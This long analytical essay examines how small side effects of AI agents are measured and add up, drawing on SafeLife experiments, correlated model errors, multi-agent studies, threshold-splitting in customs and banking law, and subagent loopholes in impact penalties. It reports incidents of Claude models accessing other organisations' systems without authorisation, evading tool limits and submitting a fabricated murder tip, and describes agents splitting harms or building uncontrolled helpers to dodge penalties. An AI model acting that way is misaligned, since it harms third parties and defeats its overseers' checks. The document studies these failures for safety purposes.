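*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test for side effects. SafeLife is a game on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for removing red cells or for building patterns on blue squares. Its reward leaves out green patterns, because the aim is to find out whether it can learn to be careful in general. Many of these patterns are fragile, and the tests measure how much of the green the agent disrupts while working.

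Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by letting each board continue to run in two versions, one with the agent and one without. They average 1,000 snapshots of each version, then calculate how far the cells of each colour would have to move to turn one average into the other. By this measure, moving a pattern one square is a small effect and destroying it is a large one.

Some agents were trained only to score points. Others also lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the goals and the agent itself. The table gives average results on 100 levels of each type for agents that had to remove red cells. The random patterns, shown in yellow, come from cells that keep producing new life. Damage is given as a percentage of the maximum possible.

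| Penalty weight | Still boards: task score | Still boards: green damage | Random boards: task score | Random boards: green damage | Random boards: yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 27% | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 21% | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 19% | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 12% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

On still boards, a weight of 1.0 reduced the damage by about a third and lowered performance modestly. Higher weights made the agent safer mainly by making it do less. On random boards, even the lowest weight led the agent to destroy almost all the yellow patterns, because new yellow cells made the board differ from its starting state. This is a larger version of the sushi problem. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of just 0.1 cut the share of levels it completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

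The 9% yellow damage in the top row may just be random variation. Two runs of the same random board differ even if nobody touches them, and with 1,000 snapshots the difference comes to about 10%. Below this noise floor, testers cannot tell an agent's effect from chance. Averaging over more games does not remove the noise, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of snapshots, so reducing it from 10% to 1% would take 100,000 snapshots, and reaching 0.1% would take ten million. The noise floor therefore works as a cutoff that depends on how much computing power the testers have. The FDA's old limit for aflatoxin had the same defect, since it depended on what chemists could detect.

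### Why the formulas were hard to use

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues collected the problems with impact measures, several of which concern the baseline. Doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot but not for a program driving a car on a motorway. The stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing its own good work, but it also gives the agent no credit for cleaning up after itself. For example, if an agent opens the front door to go shopping, wind may blow in and break a vase. The measure penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door behind it.

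Better prediction can make an agent less useful. In a chaotic world, any ordinary movement may change the weather somewhere. An agent that can foresee such changes has to count them all, so it either does nothing or needs a side-effect penalty weighted so low that it also tolerates serious harm. Lindner and colleagues want a measure that distinguishes an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. They do not want to make agents worse at prediction, since an agent needs foresight to avoid side effects.

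Their example of a chemical plant shows why measuring size alone doesn't work. An AI system controls the plant and loses points for each kilogram of waste. One reaction releases a little toxic waste, and another releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The system prefers the toxic reaction because its waste weighs less. Changing the penalty per kilogram doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down if the penalty is high and still releases the toxic waste if it is low. A cutoff in kilograms would fail for the same reason, much as a cutoff in seconds failed to capture what annoyed Rob Pike.

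Finding the right weight is also difficult. Designers often start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent behaves well. But the range of useful weights may be very narrow. If the agent works safely only between 0.0042 and 0.0048, a designer who lowers the weight in steps of 0.001 goes from 0.005, where the agent does nothing, to 0.004, where it is unsafe.

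Lindner and colleagues suggest possible solutions to some of these problems. An impact measure could compare probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, instead of single histories, so that random changes in the weather would not count against the agent. The agent could also ask its designer for advice when its impact score passes a threshold, instead of deciding by itself whether the harm is worthwhile.

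### Testing agents that use real tools

SafeLife can rerun a board without the agent, but testers of a language-model agent cannot rerun a receptionist's morning without the second confirmation. Many recent tests, such as *Task Success Is Not Enough*, therefore compare what an agent did with what it had permission to do, which doesn't require working out what would have happened otherwise.

Results depend heavily on test conditions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports a destructive-action rate of 18–25% in programming sessions whose openings the testers had written, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's automated monitoring, Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%.

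Those percentages are rates per response, so even a tiny one can add up to many incidents when a system gives many responses. At a million responses a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 circumvented restrictions a day.

A small test is unlikely to detect rare side effects. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Forty-three runs were enough to reveal behaviour that common, but if the true rate had been one in 1,000, there would have been a 96% chance of seeing no cases. Testers would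 need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once.

Companies can search much larger numbers of records after the fact. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each session, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It missed a fourth at first because the search had left out some sessions with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

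That conclusion uses the severity of the four known incidents as its threshold, so there could still be many less severe ones. If one session in a million had caused some lesser harm, the transcripts would include about 481 such sessions.

### Written rules without a number

Developers now also give their models written instructions about side effects. OpenAI tells its models to disturb outsiders as little as possible, and Anthropic criticizes refusals that cite highly unlikely harms, but neither instruction includes a numerical cutoff.

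These instructions resemble *U = u − µR* with no value for *µ*, so the model has to judge how much a side effect matters in each case. This avoids some of the problems with impact measures, since a model that understands the word "toxic" can tell poison from oxygen without relying on weight. But it also makes the instructions harder to check. Anyone can calculate whether a message exceeded a five-second limit, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a model has disturbed strangers as little as possible.

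### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026 Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. On 18 July the model filled in a form on the site, saying it might know something about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

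Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Two days later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of misbehaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
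- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified "had minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

The police found no sign of a breach in their systems and said their own safeguards had limited the tip's impact. But these safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information", they said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

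Anthropic and the police mostly agreed that the tip had changed very little. Anthropic was describing that effect, while the police were judging the kind of act it was, a false statement to murder investigators made while posing as a possible witness. They mentioned the victims' grieving families, who have an interest in an honest investigation however few minutes a detective loses. Auditors similarly distinguish a hidden bribe from an honest mistake of the same amount.

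Even a measure of impact would give a different answer if somebody applied it before the model submitted the form, when nobody could be sure that the spam filter would work. Suppose that one false tip in 20 gets through and takes up four hours of a detective's time. Each submission then takes up an average of 12 minutes, although 19 out of 20 take up none. The test also chose pages at random and could have reached other sensitive sites. Fortune reports that in a separate incident an Anthropic model submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped first. If the measure covers the whole testing process, one blocked tip is weak evidence of how much harm to expect.

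For 72 days, Anthropic did not know that its model had contacted the police. It might not have noticed a more convincing tip any sooner, and the police could have spent that time following a false lead.

Although Anthropic reported that the tip had almost no effect, it shut down the testing process, added a new check for future tests, and turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Those precautions make sense if the tip was a warning about what the same process might do next.

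## How do tiny effects add up across many actions and many AI agents?

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a single act, but a popular AI agent may act a million times a day. Its total effect depends on how often it acts, whether its small effects cancel out, and whether many of them tend to go wrong at once.

### Seventeen minutes or 28 hours

If each of *N* effects is below a cutoff *c*, together they can total almost *N × c*. With a cutoff of five seconds per message, a million bookings a day could take up almost five million seconds of strangers' time, or about 1,390 hours, without any message reaching the cutoff.

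The total gets that large only if the effects are in the same direction. Suppose the booking assistant rewords its requests, and each new wording is equally likely to save a receptionist one second or take up one more. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is one second. If the effects are independent, most of the gains and losses cancel, and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of *N*. For a million bookings, that is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

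A bias adds up across bookings instead of canceling out. If the new wordings add a hundredth of a second on average, a million bookings take 10,000 seconds longer in total, or nearly three hours. That is ten times the random spread of the total. In a single booking, though, the bias is only a hundredth of the random variation, so the designers would need to study roughly 40,000 bookings to have a fair chance of noticing it. The effect of the needless confirmation is all bias because it never saves anyone time.

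Effects can also be correlated, meaning that they tend to go the same way on the same day. If each effect has a standard deviation *s* and every pair has a correlation *r*, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is:

*variance = N × s² × (1 + (N − 1) × r)*

The first part, *N × s²*, is the variance of the total if the *N* effects were independent. The rest comes from correlation between pairs, because each effect can be correlated with *N − 1* others. The table applies the formula to a million bookings with a spread of one second each. The last column gives the number of independent bookings whose average would vary as much.

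| Correlation between bookings | Spread of the daily total | Equivalent number of independent bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 24 minutes | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 hours | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 28 hours | 100 |
| 1 | 278 hours | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to see in a small sample, but it makes the daily total a hundred times as variable. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write the same formula for the average effect:

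*variance of the average = (1 − r) × s² / N + r × s²*

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. With a correlation of 0.01, the average effect per booking has a spread of at least a tenth of a second, however many bookings the assistant makes.

### One accident or a million at once

Repeated risks follow a different formula. If each act has an independent probability *p* of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *N* acts is:

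*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

For a one-in-a-million risk taken a million times, this is about 63%.

Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the bookings share a hidden fault that would make every booking that day go wrong. Each booking still carries a one-in-a-million risk, and the expected number of accidents is still one. But the chance of any accident falls from 63% to one in a million, and if the fault is present, a million accidents happen together. A cutoff on probability would let the designers ignore this risk. A total allowance stated as an average would treat the two cases as equal, so a designer who fears a catastrophe also has to limit how much the total can vary.

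The group-audit model in the Journal of Accountancy also doesn't hold if failures are correlated. If its five subsidiaries either all fail or all pass, the chance that more than two fail rises from 0.12% to 5%, above the target of 2%. If all five failed, undetected errors of $2.5 million each would total $12.5 million, against a limit of $5 million.

### When the receptionist can't keep up

Adding up seconds assumes that each one does as much harm as the last, but small loads often do almost no harm until their total passes some limit. Suppose 10,000 people's assistants each have a 9% chance of writing to the same restaurant today, and the receptionist can handle 1,000 messages before she starts missing phone calls. She gets 900 on average. If the assistants act independently, the standard deviation is about 29 messages, and the chance that she gets more than 1,000 is below one in 1,000.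 If the correlation between any two assistants' decisions to write is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 290, and the chance rises to roughly one in three.

The average number of messages is the same in both cases. Kagan's argument about crates is a way to estimate the effect of one more message when nobody knows how close the tipping point is. Correlation affects how often the receptionist reaches that point.

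### Why copies of one model err together

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses, and usually the same instructions. Given the same input, each copy is equally likely to give a particular response. If one copy misreads a restaurant's booking rules, other copies that read the same page will probably misread them too. This is a good reason to treat a model's answers as policies, as Anthropic's constitution does.

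*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measures the losses such similarity can cause. In the main test, nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it to either of two servers. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could process six jobs, and server B could process two, so eight of the nine jobs could be done. The status report still listed A as down, but every agent saw a record that A had just completed a job.

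Four of the five models tested sent nearly every request to A, so A completed about six jobs and B was almost idle. If the other eight agents all choose A, the ninth would be certain to succeed at B but has only a two-in-three chance at A, even though A looks like the sensible choice for a single agent.

The agents could not see each other's choices, so they were not copying one another. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. When the nine agents got different numbers, those running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs, up from 6. When all nine got the same number, they completed 5.12, because whole groups reacted to it in the same way. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also did best with different numbers, but Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever number it saw. Varying the input therefore makes some models' choices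 less alike, but not others'.

The experiment also had a tipping point. When Haiku's groups had only six jobs left, or had a second round to submit them in, sending every job to A wasted nothing.

### Would another company's model make the same mistake?

Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would produce. Random guessing is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but shared errors add up in the same way whatever their cause.

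Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to answer 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, while averaging three independent forecasts would reduce it by two-thirds.

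The figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Each error is the gap between a forecast and an outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all the models. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any belief about the events.

Ross and colleagues tried to remove such common causes. They gave seven models 64 trading decisions, removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. More capable pairs of models were again more alike. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no significant effect of two models coming from the same company, but they had only 21 pairs to compare.

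Similar behaviour among AI agents can also be useful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every AI trader read the same false commentary claiming the asset was worth 25–30% less than it seemed, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders.

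Brian Hedden, who defended the expected effects of single purchases, is also less worried than most about shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that using one algorithm for every decision in fields such as hiring and lending is less problematic than critics have supposed. The arithmetic partly supports this conclusion. Correlation does not change the average total, and one good algorithm used everywhere may have less bias than several worse ones, but correlation does make rare bad outcomes much worse.

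### Eight coders and a missed diagnosis

Agents that work as a team can also fail because each may leave the overall result to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

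The agents had to choose between safety and cost because they could not meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging the rest of the 100 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The teams more often chose cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

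Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove the cause. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviour explained the gap much less well, and Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the first task, had the smallest.

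The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write down what safety required. Having agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help.

Although the missed patients were not a tiny effect, each coder had a reason to treat them as outside its own task, much as each bandit in Glover's village could overlook a single bean. Adding more agents does not help if they all leave out the same thing.

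### Sixteen assistants with one budget

The coders had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each work for a different person but draw on the same limited resource. It tested five models in 77 scenarios, in which the agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. It compared these agents with a single coordinator that handled everyone's requests.

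In the budget scenarios, four to 16 researchers each had work of varying importance, and together they wanted more computing than they could afford. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

Agents in larger teams not only interfered with each other but were also less likely to act. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did, an average of 2.6 active agents per small team and 1.6 per large one. Adding a lead agent that only directed the others improved the results at every team size. When the lead was also told to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

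In the group orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was available to that agent when it committed in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without it.

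Separate agents sometimes did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, a few added instructions, such as not to offer an urgent patient a later date, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% without those instructions. The separate agents' poor results therefore depend partly on how people set them up.

### One percentage point among 1.2 billion users

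A developer could also deliberately cause a small effect by having a chatbot nudge its users' opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved about one percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

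OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If one in 100 of them changed their answer to a yes-or-no question, that would be 12 million people. But the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, which at that scale means anything from 19 million people moving the wrong way to 44 million moving the intended way. The participants were also paid to use the chatbot at least ten times a week, yet 40% of the group never encountered an argument about basic income. The 12 million therefore illustrates how large an effect an experiment of this size can fail to detect, and should not be read as a forecast.

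The chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, so it pushed supporters one way and opponents the other. Much of this effect would cancel out across a whole population. A company that wanted a particular result would push everyone in the same direction, and the total effect would grow with the number of users.

Whether the total mattered would then depend on whether it pushed the vote past the tipping point. One extra percentage point would carry a proposal heading for 49.5% of the vote but wouldn't change the result for one heading for 40%. Velez and colleagues likewise say that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

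To measure the one-point shift four times as precisely, researchers would need 16 times as many people, about 41,000. Few academics could afford that, but a chatbot company could easily do it. Outsiders can instead examine what the chatbot writes, because covert persuasion has to appear there. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for politically slanted changes in its answers. An auditor could find the slant this way even if its effect on each reader was too small to measure.

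### Who can see the total?

A company that runs all the copies of an agent can count what they do. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026, in which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Because the copies are identical, a developer that finds a bias can also correct it in all of them at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) proposes assessing all of a bank's or a market's agents together, since their combined risk may exceed what an institution tolerates even if each agent looks acceptable.

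Agents with different owners have no such common record. Suppose ten companies sell booking assistants, and each limits its needless messages to ten hours of strangers' time a day. Strangers can lose 100 hours a day even if every company keeps to its limit. None of the companies has the figures to apply a global cutoff, so Lundgren and Stefánsson's choice between a local and a global cutoff is no longer only a problem of calculation. If all ten products run on the same model, their mistakes will also be correlated, but each company sees only its own logs.

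The companies also can't easily appoint a lead. Paliskara and colleagues warn that one may not be available when agents with different owners meet by chance. Ross and colleagues point out that each company wants the most capable model for itself, even if a greater variety of models would make everyone safer.

Sometimes an outsider can see more of the total than any of the owners. A restaurant can count the messages it gets from all ten assistants, though it may not know which of them run on the same model. Insurers have a financial reason to look for such shared dependencies, because one fault could bring them thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, calls this accumulation risk. The term covers failures of something many customers depend on, outside events such as a court ruling that makes many customers liable, and harmful interactions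 between different companies' agents. But insurers learn about harm mainly from claims, and people don't file claims for losses as small as one second of a receptionist's time.

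## Can a threshold be exploited by splitting harm into small parts?

People who know where a threshold lies can divide something large into parts that each fall below it. Customs officers and banks have dealt with this for decades, and an AI agent could learn to split things this way without anyone intending it. The ten companies whose booking assistants together waste 100 hours a day are a different case, because they are not trying to get round a limit.

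### Parcels worth less than $800

In 1938 Congress let customs officers waive the duty on goods worth up to $1 that one person imported in one day, because collecting the duty cost more than it was worth. Congress raised the limit to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016. Officers processed 139 million of these duty-free parcels in 2015 and over 1.36 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026).

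The higher limit was only one cause. The agency also cites online shopping, the pandemic and an easier electronic procedure that it introduced in 2019. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive puts the value of the exempt goods at $64.6 billion in 2024, or less than $50 a parcel. Because the average was that low, at least three-quarters of the parcels must have been worth less than $200, so the old limit would have covered them too.

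The exemption also rewarded retailers for shipping from abroad directly to customers. A retailer that shipped 10,000 shirts worth $40 each to a warehouse in the United States owed duty on $400,000 of goods. If it instead mailed each shirt from abroad to the customer who had ordered it, each customer imported one $40 shirt and nobody owed duty. The regulation barred splitting a single order to avoid duty, but it didn't cover these shipments because each customer had placed a separate order.

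Some sellers cut their prices to get under the limit, which the American Action Forum's *Destroying De Minimis* counts as a benefit to consumers. Others lied about what their goods were worth. Customs staff estimated 34.8 million violations of various kinds in 2024 among parcels that used the electronic procedure.

President Trump suspended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025 and for all countries on 29 August 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency law he had relied on did not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not address the exemption, and Trump renewed the suspension the same day. In June the customs agency suspended the exemption indefinitely under its own powers, and in August a trade court rejected a challenge to the president's suspension, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026). A law passed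 in July 2025 abolishes the exemption from 1 July 2027. Separate exemptions for small gifts and travellers' purchases remain.

The European Union has also ended a similar exemption for goods worth up to €150, as Rijo notes in *Explaining de minimis* (2026).

The American agency considered ending the exemption for only some goods, but it thought importers would find ways around a partial change. It was defending a decision that the president and Congress had already made, so it had little reason to look hard for a compromise. Still, exempting some goods and taxing others gives importers a reason to make their goods qualify for the exemption.

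### Cheques for $9,500

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of that size but could accept a cashier's cheque, and lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He paid off $76,000 with eight cheques for $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each. When the staff said they would have to report the two purchases, the couple cancelled them.

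A jury convicted Ratzlaf of "structuring", the offence of splitting a transaction to keep a bank from reporting it, though nobody accused him of getting the cash illegally.

A cash deposit of $9,500 does no more harm than one of $10,500, but U.S. banks must report only the larger one. The law punishes people who split deposits to avoid this reporting because investigators use the reports to find laundered money. Congress created the offence in 1986 because drug dealers were converting their cash in small amounts and several appeals courts had held that this was not a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*.

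Other kinds of splitting are legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority cited a stamp duty of two cents on cheques for $20 or more. Someone who owed $20 could avoid the duty by writing two $10 cheques, and in 1873 the Court had seen nothing wrong with that. The majority also pointed out that people might split cash deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal.

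Congress changed the law within months. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, prosecutors now need to prove only that a person meant to avoid the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Higher thresholds would spare banks and honest customers some trouble, but anyone who wanted to avoid a report could still split money into amounts below the new threshold.

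### One hundred questions for a receptionist

Ratzlaf knew about the threshold and planned around it. An AI agent can end up doing the same merely because its designers set no penalty for effects below a cutoff.

Suppose the booking assistant loses 0.001 points for each second of a stranger's time it uses, but its designers exempt any message that takes less than five seconds to deal with. A customer with allergies wants to know what is in each of a restaurant's 100 dishes, and getting the answers earns the assistant 0.2 points. A single questionnaire would take the receptionist 300 seconds. If the assistant asks about each dish in a separate message, each one takes her four seconds. The total rises to 400 seconds because she has to open 100 messages.

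The questionnaire scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the assistant would rather do nothing. The 100 messages score the full 0.2, because the time each one wastes is below the limit and isn't counted. If every second counted, they would score −0.2. The cutoff therefore leads the assistant to choose the option that wastes the most time.

The assistant can evade the threshold without knowing it. If it learns by trial and error, it will sometimes happen to send several short messages instead of a single long one. Those attempts earn more points, so training makes them more common.

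A cutoff on probability has the same weakness. If a plan has 100 steps, and each carries slightly less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of stranding a guest, an agent that ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 ignores all of them. Together, the risks come to almost 1 in 1,000. In Smith's asbestos example, a person could make a risk disappear by describing it in more detail. Tail discounting prevents this because it gives the same answer however someone lists the outcomes. But it still fails if the agent divides the act itself into steps and applies tail discounting to one step at a time.

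### Acting through a helper

A few weeks after going from bank to bank himself, Ratzlaf gave three other people cash to buy more cheques. American law also makes it an offence to help with structuring, but an impact measure may not count what an agent's helpers do.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) examines this in a gridworld. An agent earns a reward when a robot reaches a blue button. It loses points if it becomes better able to reach a red button, which stands for any power that the designers want to limit. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the penalty is meant to make the agent take a long detour. But the agent can instead build a second robot and send it by the short route. That trip incurs no penalty, because the penalty depends on what the agent itself could do and the agent has not moved.

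This works only if the agent gives up some control over its helper. If the agent could order the helper to go to the red button, the helper's position would increase the agent's power, and the penalty would rise. The measure therefore gives the agent a reason to build helpers it cannot fully control, the kind designers should worry about most.

The agent would still lose points if the helper headed for the red button on its own, because the agent could then count on it to get there. So a limit on what the agent *could* do becomes a weaker limit on what the helper *does*. A penalty for losing power as well as gaining it, like the one in Turner's attainable utility preservation, is harder to escape because the agent must then keep some control over the helper. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could probably satisfy both conditions. His examples are small grids with one or two buttons, so they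 show that the gap exists but not how often a real system would find it.

One remedy is to count the helper's effects as the agent's own, but this requires defining what counts as a helper. In Armstrong's example, a boulder rolling towards the blue button could replace the second robot, and since a boulder has no goals, we can't ask what it could have done with different ones.

Language-model agents have simpler ways to use helpers. The booking assistant could get around a limit on each account by having another company's assistant ask the restaurant half of the 100 questions, or by starting ten copies of itself, each with its own allowance.

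### Adding up the parts

One defence is to add the parts together before applying the cutoff. American customs law did this by setting its $800 limit per person per day, and banks add up each customer's cash transactions for the day.

Somebody then has to find out whom each part belongs to. A parcel's documents often did not properly identify its final recipient. U.S. Customs and Border Protection had planned to reject parcels automatically from September 2024 once a person's total for the day passed $800. *Delay in ACE Automation of De Minimis $800 Threshold* reports that the agency postponed this after complaints from the industry and planned to begin with only a warning in January 2025. The $800 limit was more than eight years old by then.

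The period over which a limit adds up amounts also matters. The American limit applied daily, so someone who placed a new $800 order every day could import $292,000 of goods a year without paying duty. The EU's ceiling on state aid covers three years, which leaves much less room for this. The American limit also counted each buyer's imports, which was the wrong total at least for large retailers, because one seller could use the exemption for millions of buyers.

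Adding up harm by purpose would catch the 100 messages even if the assistant spread them over 100 days or several helpers, because they all serve one customer's request. But the designers would have to keep records of what all customers wanted, which would somewhat reduce their privacy. Someone other than the assistant would also have to decide which acts belong together, because the assistant could list 100 questions as 100 purposes.

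### Charging from the first second

Another defence is to drop the cutoff and penalise every effect, with a penalty that starts from zero. Let *f(x)* be the penalty for one effect of size *x*. If an agent splits that effect into *n* equal parts, the total penalty changes from *f(x)* to *n × f(x/n)*. The two are always equal only if the penalty is proportional to size, so a smoothly rising penalty isn't enough. The table applies several rules to the restaurant's 100 dishes.

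| Rule | Charge for one questionnaire | Charge for 100 messages | Cheaper for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message under 5 seconds is free | 300 | 0 | messages |
| Free only if the day's total is under 5 seconds | 300 | 400 | questionnaire |
| Every second counts equally | 300 | 400 | questionnaire |
| Square of each message's seconds | 90,000 | 1,600 | messages |
| Square root of each message's seconds | 17 | 200 | questionnaire |

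A squared penalty rewards splitting almost as much as a cutoff does, though designers might choose it because it penalizes large harms severely. A square-root penalty instead gives the assistant a reason to combine harms, because each extra second in the same message adds less to the penalty than the one before. Relative reachability similarly penalizes the tenth broken vase less than the first.

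A proportional charge has neither problem, but somebody must measure every effect, which a cutoff was meant to avoid. The customs agency argues that measurement has become easy, since importers now file electronically and software checks the entries and collects the duty. Supply Chain Dive reports that in 2025 the agency collected more than $1 billion on over 246 million low-value shipments that would previously have been exempt, or about $4 each.

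That figure doesn't include the change's effects on everyone else. Postal shipments to the United States were down 81% on the day the exemption ended, according to *CBP has processed nearly 24 million parcels that would have been duty-free* (Baertlein, 2025). The American Action Forum had warned of delays and higher prices, especially for the low-income households that it says bought most of the parcels. In October 2026 the agency also proposed new filing requirements for goods worth up to $2,500, with comments due by 7 December, according to *Low-Value Shipments* (NoticeWatch, 2026).

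### Punishing the intention

The law on structuring keeps the threshold but denies its benefit to anyone who deliberately splits money to stay below it. This covers methods that no rule for adding up deposits has addressed, such as making them on different days or through different people. Similarly, the SEC's staff refuse to excuse small errors that managers make on purpose.

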